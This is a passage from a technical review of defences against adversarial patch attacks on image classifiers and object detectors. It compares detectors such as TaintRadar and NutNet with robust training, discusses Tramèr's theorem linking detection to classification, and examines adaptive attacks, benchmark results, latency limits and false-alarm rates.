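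For TaintRadar and the digital glasses, the FPR was 5.5% and the FNR 26.6%. The face recognizer was over 98% accurate, so its clean error was at most about 2%. These three rates add up to roughly 34%, which leaves a robust accuracy with detection of about 66%. The table adds two other tests from the same paper. The video test used footage of a banana with and without a printed toaster patch.

| Test | FPR | FNR | Clean error | Robust accuracy with detection, at least |
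|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaintRadar, digital glasses | 5.5% | 26.6% | about 2% | about 66% |
| SentiNet, digital glasses | 2% | 99.3% | about 2% | 0% |
| TaintRadar, video of a printed patch | 0.2% | 11.4% | 0% | about 88% |

TaintRadar makes a large difference on this scale. Without a detector, the face recognizer's robust accuracy against these glasses was about 2% at best.

The bound is pessimistic because it counts a face twice if the detector both flags the clean photograph and misses the attacked one. If the three kinds of failure overlapped as much as possible, the risk would equal the largest of them, 26.6%, and the robust accuracy with detection would be about 73%. So the robust accuracy for these glasses is between 66% and 73%.

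A bigger problem is that the 66% may be too high. The definition uses the worst attack that the threat model allows, but Li's group made the glasses to fool only the recognizer, without trying to get past TaintRadar. The 66% therefore applies only to that fixed attack, and glasses designed to evade the detector too could lower it.

The common scale also doesn't show how often a system names attacked faces correctly, which is what Wu's group cared about. A system that names 66 of 100 attacked faces correctly gets the same score as one that names none and rejects 66. TaintRadar is close to the second case, because it rejects almost all the attacked faces that it is credited with handling correctly. *GAT* (2019), which combines a classifier with detectors, also counts any attacked image it rejects as properly handled. This seems reasonable for a gate, but for a car it means counting an unnecessary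 emergency stop as a success.

*Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023) raises a related concern that rejecting many images an attacker has changed only slightly is wasteful, because a classifier could often label them correctly. It would help if papers reported the shares of right, withheld and wrong answers under attack, so that a model's owner could decide how much each outcome matters.

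### Why TaintRadar's 66% can't be ranked against Wu's results

The 66% for glasses cannot be reliably compared with the accuracies above 90% that rectangle training reached against small patches. Even comparing only the results for glasses would be unreliable, although the two groups' tests look alike. Both groups started from the VGG-Face network, followed the glasses attack of Sharif's group and allowed up to 300 attack steps.

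Wu's test was easier for the defender in one respect, because the network had only ten people to tell apart, while Li's had 2,622.

The attacker's goal also differed. In Wu's test, the attack succeeded if the glasses made the network output any wrong name. In Li's test, the glasses had to make the network output one particular name, and the search for a pattern stopped once the network was 95% confident in that name. Wu's attacker had the easier goal, so this difference makes Wu's test harder for the defender.

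The most important difference is which system the attacks targeted. Wu's group computed new glasses against each hardened network, so the attack took the defence into account. Li's glasses were computed against the recognizer alone, which gives the detector a considerable advantage, and there is no simple way to correct for it.

These differences don't all favour the same defence, so we can't say which would do better in a matched test. Such a test would need the same people, frames and goal, with glasses computed against each complete defence. It wouldn't need much training, since Wu's retraining was short and TaintRadar needs none.

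### Using a detector and robust training together

An owner who can retrain the model can use both robust training and detection. One option is to put a detector around the hardened network. Another is to build the ability to reject into the classifier itself. *ATRO* (2020) does this during adversarial training by letting the classifier abstain when its confidence is too low. GAT instead uses an ordinary classifier to pick a label, then a detector for that label to score the image. The system rejects the image if the score is below a threshold.

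How much a combination gains depends on whether its parts fail on the same images. An attack succeeds unnoticed only if the network is wrong and the detector is silent:

$$P(\text{unnoticed}) = P(\text{wrong}) \times P(\text{missed} \mid \text{wrong})$$

Suppose a hardened network misclassifies 20 of 100 attacked images, and a detector misses 25 of the same 100. The table shows what could happen to these images and includes a detector around an ordinary network for comparison. It assumes that every attack fools the ordinary network.

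| Defence | Right answer | Withheld | Wrong answer, unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardened network alone | 80 | 0 | 20 |
| Detector around an ordinary network | 0 | 75 | 25 |
| Both, failures unrelated | 20 | 75 | 5 |
| Both, detector misses every misread image | 5 | 75 | 20 |
| Both, detector catches every misread image | 25 | 75 | 0 |

If the failures are unrelated, the combination reduces unnoticed errors from 20 to 5, but the detector also withholds 60 answers that would have been right. The gate's owner would probably accept that trade, while a car maker might not. In the worst case, all 20 errors still go unnoticed and the detector withholds 75 right answers. In either case, the combination also brings false alarms on clean images and any loss of clean accuracy from the retraining.

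How many right answers a detector blocks depends on what it looks for. A detector that recognizes patches in the image, such as Kumar and Agarwal's, would raise an alarm whether or not the patch had any effect. TaintRadar instead checks the support for the predicted label. If the hardened network labels a doctored stop sign "stop", that support comes mostly from the sign itself, so TaintRadar would probably raise no alarm and let the right answer through, but nobody would learn that the sign had been doctored. This is an inference from how the method works, since Li and colleagues tested it only on ordinarily trained networks.

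TaintRadar and rectangle training also both seem to struggle when a patch leaves too little of the real object visible, so an image that defeats one defence is more likely to defeat the other. The figure of 5 in the table is therefore probably optimistic for large patches.

In Li's video test, TaintRadar missed 68 of the 598 frames in which the patch fooled the network, and the researchers suggest judging five consecutive frames together. If the misses were independent and three alarms out of five were enough to flag a group, the detector would miss only about 1% of such groups. But neighbouring frames show the same patch from nearly the same angle, so the misses probably come in runs, which would make the gain smaller.

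Measurements of the gain from a reject option are easier to find for faint changes than for patches. Tramèr collected results for certified defences on CIFAR-10, which don't depend on how strong the attempted attacks were. With changes of up to 8 levels per pixel, robust accuracy was 33% for a certified classifier that must always answer and 37% for one with a reject option. The two came from different groups with different training methods, so rejection may not account for the whole difference. Even if it does, 4 points is a small gain. Tramèr argues that a detection option can't help robustness much in general, although his proof doesn't cover patches.

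For patches, the closest measurement in this literature is Saxena and Verma's, which combines retraining with masking instead of detection. Their retraining helped so much because it prepared the network for the masks that the defence would use. Rectangle training might also help TaintRadar, which covers part of the image and relies on the network to recognize the rest. Testing this would require running TaintRadar on a rectangle-trained network and counting how many of the misclassified images it fails to detect.

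## Whether detectors hold against an attacker who knows them

Most of the detection rates so far come from attacks that target only the guarded model. An attacker who knows about the detector will also try to evade it, and detectors have a poor record against such attackers.

### Ten detectors in 2017

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors from seven papers on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. These detectors were designed to find faint changes to the whole image, not patches. Carlini and Wagner considered an attacker who doesn't know that a detector exists, one who knows everything about it, and one who knows how it works but has no access to the trained version.

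Even against the unaware attacker, six of the ten detectors did much worse than their designers claimed. Against the fully informed attacker, five gave no extra protection, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple images.

Detectors could do far worse against an attacker who knew about them than against one who did not. One group retrained its network with an extra label for adversarial examples, and the network caught 98.5% of the unaware attacker's attempts on handwritten digits. The informed attacker succeeded every time and had to increase the average change to the image by only 10%.

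The detector that held up best ran the network 30 times with random parts switched off, and raised an alarm if the answers varied too much. It caught 95% of the CIFAR-10 attacks that weren't designed to evade it. When Carlini and Wagner first tried to evade it, it still caught 60%. After they worked out why their attack had failed, their next attempt succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10 this took changes about five times as large, although people still couldn't see them. Carlini and Wagner considered this detector the only one of the ten that was "not completely broken". Keeping the trained system secret didn't help much, since attacks developed on a similar system still worked on 90% of the digits.

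This detector would have looked fairly strong if Carlini and Wagner had stopped after their first attempt. A high detection rate can result from a good defence or a weak attack. Carlini and Wagner therefore asked designers to attack their own detectors, using a strong method and full knowledge of how they work, and to report the TPR at an FPR of 1%.

The pattern continued after 2017. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) summarizes work in which researchers circumvented seven of nine defences from a leading 2018 conference, and later broke all thirteen that they examined from 2018 to 2020. Those counts include defences other than detectors. The same summary describes adversarial training as still robust in practice, despite its drawbacks. Some designers now test their detectors more strictly. *GraphRectify* (2026), which transfers a trained detector from one network to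 another, uses attacks on the classifier and the detector together in its final evaluation.

### A robust detector contains a slow classifier

Past failures don't prove that the next detector will fail, but Tramèr gives a more general reason to doubt that it will hold. He proves that a very good detector would also solve the harder problem of classifying attacked images correctly.

Suppose that a network with a detector, $f_{\text{det}}$, has a robust risk with detection of $\beta$ against all changes of size up to $\epsilon$. In other words, an attacker can make it fail on a share $\beta$ of images. The theorem states that anyone can turn it into a classifier $f_{\text{clf}}$ that never rejects an image and fails on no more than the same share, as long as the changes are half as large:

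$$R_{\text{det}}^{\epsilon}(f_{\text{det}}) = \beta \quad\Longrightarrow\quad R^{\epsilon/2}(f_{\text{clf}}) \le \beta$$

Given a possibly attacked image $\hat{x}$, the new classifier works as follows:

1. Run the detector on $\hat{x}$. If it accepts the image, return its label.
2. If it rejects the image, search all images within a distance of $\epsilon/2$ for one that it accepts, and return that image's label.
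3. If there is no such image, guess.

To see why this works, suppose the detector is robust on a clean image $x$ with correct label $y$. This means it labels $x$ as $y$, and for every image within $\epsilon$ of $x$, it either outputs $y$ or rejects the image. The attacker now changes $x$ into some $\hat{x}$ at most $\epsilon/2$ away.

If the detector accepts $\hat{x}$, the label must be $y$, because $\hat{x}$ is within $\epsilon$ of $x$. If the detector rejects it, the search in step 2 is sure to find something, because the clean image itself is within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ and the detector accepts it. The search may find some other accepted image $x'$ first, but this does no harm, since

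$$d(x, x') \le d(x, \hat{x}) + d(\hat{x}, x') \le \frac{\epsilon}{2} + \frac{\epsilon}{2} = \epsilon$$

So $x'$ is also within $\epsilon$ of the clean image, and its label must be $y$. The classifier is therefore right on every image where the detector was robust.

Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect two errors in a message can correct one. Conversely, a classifier that is robust at $\epsilon/2$ can be turned into a detector that is robust at $\epsilon$ by rejecting every image whose predicted label can be changed by a perturbation of size at most $\epsilon/2$. This detector may also reject many clean images, because it accepts only those on which the classifier is robust.

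Nobody could run either construction on a real network, because the search covers far too many images. One could therefore object that the theorem has no practical meaning. Perhaps robust classifiers are easy to build if they have unlimited time to run, in which case it isn't surprising that a good detector can be turned into one.

Tramèr replies that robust classifiers seem to be limited more by a lack of data than by computation. Adversarially trained networks can already reach 100% robust accuracy on their CIFAR-10 training images, but they do much worse on new ones. The slow classifier needs no more training data than the detector it came from, so it would be a breakthrough if it beat the best known classifiers. Tramèr admits that this is evidence rather than proof, but nobody seems to have found a way to gain robustness through a slower search.

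### What fourteen detectors claimed

The theorem lets readers quickly check any new detector by comparing its claimed robust accuracy with detection to the accuracy of the best robust classifier against attacks half the size. Tramèr did this for 14 published detectors of faint changes. In 12 cases, the claim implied that a slow classifier could be more robust than any known at the time.

The differences varied widely. The claimed figure for one CIFAR-10 detector was 75%, while the best classifier at half the distance reached 30%. For one ImageNet detector, the figures were 7% and 5%. The two detectors that passed the check had claimed figures below the best classifier's, at 66% against 79% and 30% against 55%.

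Another detector was claimed to resist changes to handwritten digits that were larger than the average distance between an image of a digit and the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker could often use changes that large to turn one digit into another, so the claim can't be right.

Tramèr attributes most of these results to weak testing, since the designers had usually tried a few fixed attacks and assumed the rest would do no better. Other researchers later broke several of the detectors completely.

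Detection can still be useful under the theorem, which allows a detector to handle changes twice as large as a classifier can. Results backed by proofs fit this well. In Tramèr's comparison on CIFAR-10, the best certified classifier had 39% robust accuracy against changes of up to 4 levels, and the best certified detector had 37% against changes of up to 8 levels.

The check also applies to newer claims. *Two Heads are Better than One* (Palumbo, Guo and colleagues, 2023) reported 73.9% on CIFAR-10 against changes of up to 8 levels for a system that can reject images, compared with 66.6% for the best classifier that must always answer. But the theorem suggests comparing the system with a classifier at 4 levels, and Tramèr puts the best of those at about 79%. The 73.9% is therefore believable, but the gain from rejection is less impressive than it looks. The theorem doesn't strictly cover this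 system, because the system also adapts to the images it classifies.

### From one patch to two

Tramèr points out that the proof doesn't apply to patches. It requires a measure of distance for which two steps of size $\epsilon/2$ never add up to more than $\epsilon$, and patch size isn't such a measure. An attacker could change a 32-pixel square in the top left corner of a photograph, and then another in the bottom right. If patch size were such a measure, both changes would fit in a 64-pixel square, but no square that size contains both corners.

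Counting the changed pixels would give a proper distance, but the detector would then have to withstand the same number of changed pixels scattered anywhere in the image. That is a much stronger requirement than a patch detector is designed to meet.

The proof still works if we count patches instead of measuring them, though this is an inference from Tramèr's argument and not a published result. Palumbo and colleagues published the closest version, which restates the construction for general sets of allowed changes but uses it for faint changes.

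*PatchGuard++* writes an image with one patch as

$$x' = (1-p) \odot x + p \odot x''$$

where $p$ is 1 inside one square of a fixed size and 0 elsewhere, and $x''$ supplies the patch's content. Let $P(x)$ be the set of all such images, with the square in any position and with any content, and let $P^2(x)$ be the set we get by doing this twice. Now suppose that a detector is robust on $x$ against any two patches. It labels $x$ as $y$, and either rejects every image in $P^2(x)$ or labels it $y$.

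The slow classifier is built as before, except that step 2 searches all images that differ from $\hat{x}$ only inside one square. If the attacker has added one patch, then $\hat{x}$ is in $P(x)$, which is part of $P^2(x)$, so $\hat{x}$ gets the label $y$ if the detector accepts it. If the detector rejects $\hat{x}$, the search can still reach the clean image by restoring the original pixels in the attacked square. Any other image it finds differs from $x$ in at most two squares, the attacker's and the one used in the search. That image is also in $P^2(x)$, so it gets the label $y$ if the detector accepts it.

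A detector that is robust to any two patches can therefore be used to build a slow classifier that is robust to any one patch. The same change to Tramèr's other proof shows that the converse also holds.

In a test with two copies of a patch, TaintRadar missed 8.5% of the patched images and wrongly flagged about 6% of clean ones. Its robust accuracy with detection was therefore at least 85% on images that the network normally gets right. If that figure held for any two patches of that size, it would imply a slow classifier that labels 85% of such images correctly despite any one patch covering about 16% of the picture. PatchCleanser certified only 46.1% of ImageNet images against patches half as large. The comparison is rough, because a proof is harder to get than a good test result, and the 46.1% also counts images that the network misclassifies without any attack. Still, the gap suggests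 that an attacker who could choose both patches freely would do much better than the fixed pair in the test.

Masking follows the same rule. If a network classifies an image correctly under each mask on its own, the defender can detect one patch, as in *Minority Reports Defense*. *PatchCleanser* guarantees the correct label against one patch only if the network is correct under every pair of masks. That condition would also be enough to detect two patches, since some pair of masks covers both and restores the correct label. Masking is practical because the defender tries at most 1,296 masked images, while step 2 would have to try every possible pattern.

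A certified detector of this kind is proven to hold against an attacker who knows it, as long as the patches stay within its limits on size and number. TaintRadar has no such proof, so the evidence for its robustness comes from tests.

### TaintRadar against informed attackers

Li and colleagues tested TaintRadar against an attacker with full knowledge of both the network and the detector. All these tests used VGG16 and ordinary scenes, with thresholds set to give a false positive rate of 6%.

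Some patches were designed to draw TaintRadar's heatmap away from themselves. The more a patch shifted the heatmap, the less often it fooled the network, and the attack never succeeded on more than 10% of images while TaintRadar was running. Li and colleagues conclude that evading the heatmap conflicts with fooling the network. This makes sense because a patch has to influence the network strongly to change its answer.

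Other patches targeted a label to which the network already assigned a high probability, so that the label would not fall as far when TaintRadar covered the patch. With universal patches, 766 of 800 images fooled the network, and TaintRadar detected 91.78% of those and missed about 63. With partial patches, 789 images fooled the network, and TaintRadar detected 68.44% and missed about 249.

Li and colleagues say that these attacks had no significant impact. That's fair for the universal patches but hard to accept for the partial ones. TaintRadar had caught 79% to 98% of patches made from a single image when the attacker didn't try to evade it, and its largest improvement over SentiNet was on partial attacks.

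They also argue that the attacker has much less freedom, since only one of the 1,000 labels is now suitable, and which one may change with the lighting or the background. This would hinder someone who wants to pass as a particular employee, but it matters less to someone who only wants a car to misread a stop sign, because almost any wrong label will do.

In the hardest test, the attacker targeted the whole system at once. The attacker could change 7% of each image and tried to get the label "toaster" past TaintRadar. The attack succeeded on 25% of 200 images, so Li and colleagues report 75% robustness.

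The true figure is probably lower. Without TaintRadar, the attack made the network misclassify 79 of the 200 images, but never as a toaster. Slightly larger ordinary patches had made it classify nearly every image as a toaster, so this attack seems to have been weak even against an unprotected network. Carlini and Wagner's experience suggests a second attempt could do considerably better.

None of these tests used adversarial glasses. Li and colleagues expect their results to apply to other tasks, but TaintRadar already performed worse on faces.

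### Tests by other groups

No other group appears to have published a re-test of TaintRadar, so the nearest evidence comes from similar detectors. Chou and colleagues ran seven informed attacks on SentiNet and found that each of its components withstood them. Testing components separately provides weaker evidence than attacking the whole system, because an attacker may be able to exploit small errors in several components at once.

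Research groups also reported different detection rates for SentiNet when the attacker wasn't trying to evade it. Chou's group and Li's group both found that it caught nearly all the toaster patches in the original test. But *Jujutsu* (2021), which presents a rival detector that also relies on a heatmap, reports that SentiNet caught only 73%, mostly because it located the patch poorly. Jujutsu's detector caught 96.89% in that comparison.

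*IAP* (2025) later got a new kind of barely visible patch past all six defences it tested, including Jujutsu. In about 70% of the images, the point that mattered most to the network, according to a standard heatmap, lay outside the patch. This is worrying for TaintRadar, which must first find the patch with a heatmap. However, *IAP* didn't test TaintRadar, whose heatmap differs slightly from the standard one.

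### Eleven defences on one benchmark

In the largest comparison so far, *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) used 13 attacks to make 94 types of patch against 11 object detectors. They pasted the patches into photographs to make 94,000 images, then measured how well each object detector still found people with each of 11 defences.

TaintRadar wasn't among the 11 defences, since it protects classifiers. Two of the 11 were certified. Like a detector, the other nine have to find the patch, but they then remove or weaken it instead of raising an alarm.

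The table gives the average precision for people, both as a mean over all attacks and object detectors and as the lowest value for any combination of attack and detector. The patches in these tests targeted only the object detectors. The last column describes separate tests by Zheng and colleagues in which the attacker also targeted the defence.

| Defence | How it looks for the patch | Average | Lowest | Against an informed attacker |
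|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30.7 | | |
| NutNet | Generative model of clean images | 76.5 | 55.8 | More vulnerable than DIFFender |
| PAD | Large segmentation model | 76.1 | 41.0 | Largely unaffected |
| NAPGuard | Network trained to box patches | 75.9 | 46.9 | Vulnerable |
| LGS (Local Gradient Smoothing) | Sharp differences between pixels | 71.6 | 29.6 | Fairly easy to bypass |
| Adyolo | Network trained to box patches | 63.1 | 26.6 | Vulnerable |
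| SAC | Network trained to outline patches | 60.9 | 20.6 | Easy to bypass |
| Jedi | Areas with unusually high entropy | 58.9 | 19.0 | Relatively robust |
| Zmask | Unusually strong internal features | 56.7 | 6.4 | Relatively robust |
| DIFFender | Diffusion model, partly random | 56.2 | 12.0 | Relatively robust |

All nine defences helped a good deal on average. But their ranking against unaware attackers is a poor predictor of their ranking against informed ones. The three defences with the lowest averages all held up relatively well against informed attackers, while LGS and NAPGuard, which had done much better against unaware ones, did not.

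Zheng and colleagues say that Jedi and Zmask held partly because they look for properties that a patch needs in order to work, so a patch without those properties does less harm. This argument resembles Li's for TaintRadar and would also apply to a stronger attacker.

They explain the results for PAD and DIFFender differently, saying that PAD's complexity and DIFFender's partial randomness make it hard to compute an attack on them. This is less reassuring, because the seven defences from 2018 that researchers circumvented had also relied on making such computations difficult, and the random detector in Carlini and Wagner's tests was defeated on the second attempt. PAD also did worse than many of its rivals in a test with printed patches, because it sometimes mistook people for patches and removed them.

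In the same benchmark, NAPGuard located patches most accurately, but NutNet allowed the fewest successful attacks despite only average accuracy in locating patches. A high detection rate is therefore not enough to show that a defence of this kind works.

Most of the defences worked less well against natural-looking patches, which might resemble a dog or a cartoon. The six defences in this test raised average precision by 11 to 43 points against one common type of unnatural patch. Against two natural-looking types, the gain was never more than about 13 points and often close to zero, and DIFFender lowered precision by 6 points in one case. These patches also did less damage, leaving average precision above 70 even without a defence, so there was less precision to recover. Earlier researchers had thought that such patches evade defences because they contain less fine detail. Zheng and colleagues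 found little difference in fine detail and suggest instead that the patches look unlike those the defences had learned from.

The two certified defences, DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker, scored lower than the best of the others. With YOLOv3 as the object detector and one patch on each image, they scored 68.5 and 69.2, compared with 87.4 for NutNet and 32.2 without a defence. Adding a second patch barely changed their scores. Zheng and colleagues give no results for three patches, and they note that ObjectSeeker's computation grows exponentially with the number of patches.

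This comparison probably makes NutNet look better than it is, since the patches weren't designed to evade any of the defences. An attacker who knows the defence can lower NutNet's score, but can't push a certified defence's score below its proven minimum. An owner who expects ordinary patches would do better with NutNet, while one who expects a determined attacker might prefer a certified defence despite its lower score.

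The benchmark compares these defences with each other but not with robust training. In the PBCAT tests, Li, Zhu and colleagues targeted each defence with their attacks, and robust training outperformed all ten alternatives.

### Retraining the guard

If the defences failed because some patches were unlike their training examples, training on more varied patches should help. Zheng and colleagues retrained SAC, Adyolo and NAPGuard on part of their collection and tested them on seven types of patch. Average precision rose by a mean of 15.09 points.

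The next table shows the scores before and after. The retraining set didn't include the last two types, which earlier researchers had designed for clothing.

| Defence | Five types in the retraining set, average | "Cloak" patches | "T-shirt" patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 61.0 → 73.9 | 4.2 → 71.3 | 34.3 → 64.5 |
| Adyolo | 67.6 → 74.2 | 18.3 → 22.4 | 8.2 → 37.5 |
| NAPGuard | 76.2 → 85.6 | 52.2 → 73.2 | 50.2 → 70.9 |

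The gains were larger on the unfamiliar patches than on the familiar ones, mostly because the scores had been lower before. The average gain was 15 points, but would be 12.5 without SAC's improvement on the cloak patches. Adyolo still failed against most of the cloak patches afterwards.

These results weaken one of the main arguments for detectors, that they avoid retraining. The owner of a finished model can leave it unchanged, but may have to keep retraining the detector network.

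That can still be worthwhile. An owner who can't change a purchased model may well be able to replace the detector, and a supplier could train one detector for many customers. However, someone has to collect patches to train it. Earlier collections were much smaller than Zheng's, with 1,011 images in APRICOT and 9,266 in GAP, and Kumar and Agarwal describe the shortage of such data as a serious limit on developing defences.

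It is also unclear how much the retraining helps against an attacker who knows the new guard. The patches in these tests targeted the object detectors, so the 15 points measure how well the guards recognize a wider range of patches, not how hard the guards are to evade. A guard retrained on a fixed collection of patches could still fail against new ones, as YOLOv5 did after training on a stockpile.

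TaintRadar doesn't need this upkeep because it isn't trained on patch examples. However, if an attacker finds a kind of patch it misses, the owner can adjust two thresholds and accept more false alarms, but can't train it to recognize the new patch.

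## Running a detector under a time limit

Li and colleagues describe TaintRadar as "readily deployable in real time-bounded DNN systems", meaning neural networks whose output is useful only if it arrives before a deadline. They base this on an average delay of about 79 milliseconds per image. Whether that is fast enough depends on the deadline and on whether the system has to wait for the check before it acts. False alarms also matter more in such systems, because a camera can take 100,000 pictures an hour and each one could trigger a false alarm.

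### Average and worst-case delay

A deadline applies to every image, so the average delay is a poor measure of whether a system meets it. Suppose a car must react to each camera image within 100 ms and usually takes 80 ms. If one image in a hundred takes 300 ms and the camera runs at 30 frames a second, the car reacts late about every three seconds. The owner needs to know the longest delay, or at least the delay on the slowest images (the tail latency), measured on the car's own computer.

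*Towards Safety-Aware Computing System Design in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) measured the latency of the ten main software modules of a self-driving system during months of field study. The modules' ranking depended on whether they were compared by average, maximum or tail latency. The module that maps occupied areas around the vehicle had a high maximum but a low average. Perception based on LiDAR, a laser scanner, took longer when many obstacles were close to the vehicle, which is when a delay is most dangerous. Once LiDAR perception took more than 100 ms, each further millisecond slowed the whole system's response much more than before.

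TaintRadar probably works well under a time limit, because it performs the same steps on every image. PatchCleanser can need many more runs of the network for an attacked image than for a clean one, so an attacker could try to make it miss its deadline rather than fool it.

Attacks that slow down object detectors already exist. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026), a survey, covers attacks that fill an image with false detections so that removing duplicate boxes takes too long. In one set of tests, four such attacks left between 152 and 300 boxes on an image. A defence that cleans up the image beforehand reduced this to 5, the same number as on a clean image. According to the survey, many defences designed against patches remain largely untested against attacks on speed.

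### How long a car or a gate can wait

*Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Optimizing Latency-Accuracy Tradeoff in Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested driving networks with artificial delays. With up to 100 ms of added delay, the vehicle completed 91.65% to 100% of routes, and collision rates were between 0 and 25%. Collisions rose sharply at 150 ms. At 200 ms, the vehicle completed at most 8.35% of routes, and collision rates were 83% to 100%.

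Sensors on self-driving vehicles typically deliver at least 10 frames a second, according to *AutoCast* (2021), which describes a system for sharing sensor data between vehicles. A vehicle that processes one frame at a time therefore has at most 100 ms for each. AutoCast's pipeline took about 80 ms from sensor data to planned path, even after careful optimization.

Under a 100 ms limit, TaintRadar would take 79 ms and leave 21 ms for everything else, including the network's own prediction. If AutoCast had to wait for a check that long, its total delay would be 159 ms. The driving tests used different vehicles and software, so their limits don't carry over exactly, but a delay of this size is clearly a problem for a car.

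A face-recognition gate allows much more time. Somebody walking up to a door would hardly notice an extra 79 ms and would probably tolerate half a second. A surveillance camera that alerts a guard allows even more, since the guard needs several seconds to react. But if the camera records 30 frames a second, a new image arrives every 33 ms, so a check that takes 79 ms can't keep up with all of them.

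### What the checks cost

Li's group ran TaintRadar on a desktop computer with an RTX 2080 Ti graphics card, where it took an average of 79 ms per image over 100 images. This was in the ImageNet setting of $K = 9$, where TaintRadar makes masks for nine labels. Each further label adds about 4 ms, so the face setting of $K = 13$ should take about 95 ms.

An owner could save time by lowering $K$ and raising $\Delta R$ to keep the false positive rate the same. But if each label takes 4 ms, even $K = 1$ would take about 47 ms, still longer than the gap between frames. Li and colleagues suggest moving work from the processor to the graphics card or doing more of it in parallel. This seems feasible because the masks for different labels don't depend on one another, but Li and colleagues don't report how much time it would save.

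SentiNet took 7.73 seconds per image on the same machine, almost 100 times as long as TaintRadar. Just running its tests on other images takes 200 extra runs of the network. TaintRadar is a large improvement, but that doesn't make it fast enough for a car.

Zheng and colleagues also measured the time per image in their benchmark of patch defences for object detectors. The table shows this time alongside the average precision for detecting people in clean images, averaged over 11 detectors, because a defence that runs on every frame mostly processes clean ones.

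| Defence | Time per image | Average precision on clean images |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 92.7 |
| SAC | 44 ms | 92.7 |
| Adyolo | 62 ms | 92.7 |
| NutNet | 71 ms | 89.4 |
| Zmask | 417 ms | 91.0 |
| NAPGuard | 459 ms | 92.7 |
| LGS | 832 ms | 86.6 |
| Jedi | 3.4 s | 87.9 |
| DIFFender | 12.2 s | 86.6 |
| PAD | about 30 s | 91.4 |

None of the nine defences can finish between two frames at 30 frames a second, and only SAC, Adyolo and NutNet take less than 100 ms. All three proved vulnerable to attackers who knew about them. The four defences that held up relatively well against such attackers took between 417 ms and about 30 seconds. LGS is also slow, at 832 ms, but is fairly easy to bypass. An owner who faces both a tight deadline and a determined attacker has no good choice among these nine.

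Some of a detector's running time may be avoidable. PAD is slow at least partly because it runs a large general-purpose segmentation model on every image. Some other defences repaint the area where they found a patch, but Zheng and colleagues found that how the area was covered made little difference overall. Filling it with black is much quicker and usually good enough.

### The same defence on different hardware

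Published running times are hard to transfer from one computer to another. The main text of Zheng's paper gives times without naming the hardware. When Kazoom and colleagues timed two of the same defences, SAC took 1.58 seconds, about 36 times as long as in the benchmark, and DIFFender took 7.98 seconds, about a third less than in the benchmark. They also report 0.92 seconds for JPEG compression, a very simple operation, so their times probably include considerable fixed overhead. Their own detector, which queries a vision-language model about each image, took about two seconds.

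*Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026) describes a lighter approach that splits the image into coarse and fine detail before passing it to the object detector. On an RTX 3080 graphics card, the simple version slowed Faster R-CNN by 3.6% and raised average precision under a patch attack by 23.45 points. The full version, which repeats the split at four levels of detail, added another 9.09 points but made the system 2.5 times slower. Hardware that can process all four levels at once might reduce that slowdown.

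Cars and cameras often use small embedded computers instead of desktop graphics cards. Chattopadhyay and colleagues designed PatchBlock for such devices. It took 0.326 seconds per image on a Tensorbook, a laptop built for machine learning, and about four times as long, 1.384 seconds, on a Jetson Orin Nano, an embedded computer. Li and colleagues report no time for TaintRadar on an embedded device, but it would presumably take considerably longer than 79 ms.

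PatchBlock runs on the CPU while the GPU classifies another image, and the researchers say this lets the system handle as many images per second as it would without PatchBlock. That is possible only if PatchBlock processes images at least as fast as the network does. At 1.384 seconds per image, it finishes fewer than one per second unless it works on several at once. Even with parallel work, each image is delayed because the network can't classify it until PatchBlock has repaired it.

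Robust training avoids these problems because it adds no step after deployment. For example, the Faster R-CNN that Li, Zhu and colleagues retrained should run as fast as before. Training can also protect a system's speed. The survey of latency attacks describes an object detector on a Jetson Orin NX that slowed to 13 frames a second under attack. Adversarial training that taught it to handle the background better raised this to 43, enough for a camera running at 30 frames a second.

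The strongest certified defences typically need 10 to 100 times as much computation as an undefended model, and the fast versions of PatchCURE by Xiang and colleagues require fine-tuning.

### False alarms by the hour

TaintRadar's false positive rate on ImageNet was 6.25%. If it checked every frame from a camera at 30 frames a second, it would raise about 1.9 false alarms a second, or 6,750 an hour. A single graphics card like the one in Li's tests could check only 12 or 13 frames a second, which would still produce almost one false alarm a second.

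The false positive rate was much lower in the banana video test, at 0.17%. Li's group made five short videos with the printed patch and five without, changing the position and angle each time. TaintRadar flagged one of the 600 clean frames and 88.63% of the frames in which the patch fooled the network.

At 30 frames a second, an FPR of 0.17% means about 180 false alarms an hour. This estimate is unreliable because it comes from one false alarm in 600 frames. Even if the frames were independent, the true rate could plausibly be between 0.004% and 0.9%, or about 5 to 1,000 false alarms an hour. The uncertainty is larger still because the frames weren't independent, and 120 frames of the same banana are closer to one independent sample than to 120. A street camera would also see far more varied scenes, so its FPR might be closer to the 6.25% from ImageNet.

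### Voting over five frames

The vote over five consecutive frames that Li and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, could also reduce false alarms. Suppose again that an alarm requires at least three suspicious frames out of five. If $p$ is the chance that TaintRadar flags a single frame, and the frames are independent, the chance of an alarm is

$$P(\text{alarm}) = \sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{5-k}$$

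For clean frames with $p = 6.25\%$, this gives a false-alarm rate of 0.22% per group. The camera produces 21,600 groups of five frames an hour, so false alarms fall from 6,750 to about 48 an hour. The vote would also miss fewer attacks, so it seems to improve both error rates.

But false alarms probably come in runs, just as misses do. If a bright lamp causes a false alarm in one frame, it will probably cause one in each of the next four. To see how much this matters, suppose that in some groups all five frames get the same verdict, while in the others the verdicts are independent.

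| Share of groups with identical verdicts | False alarms per hour | Attacked groups missed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48 | 1.2% |
| Half | about 700 | 6.3% |
| All | 1,350 | 11.4% |

In the bottom row, the vote doesn't help. False alarms fall below the original 6,750 only because the guard gets one alarm per group instead of five. Real cameras are probably between the extremes, and an owner could find out where by running the detector on a few hours of ordinary footage.

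Voting also takes time. At 30 frames a second, the fifth frame arrives 133 ms after the first and takes another 79 ms to check, so the result is ready after about 212 ms, even with enough hardware to check three frames at once. One graphics card that checks the frames in turn would need about 395 ms. The detector can stop early if the first three frames all look suspicious, but that still takes at least 146 ms.

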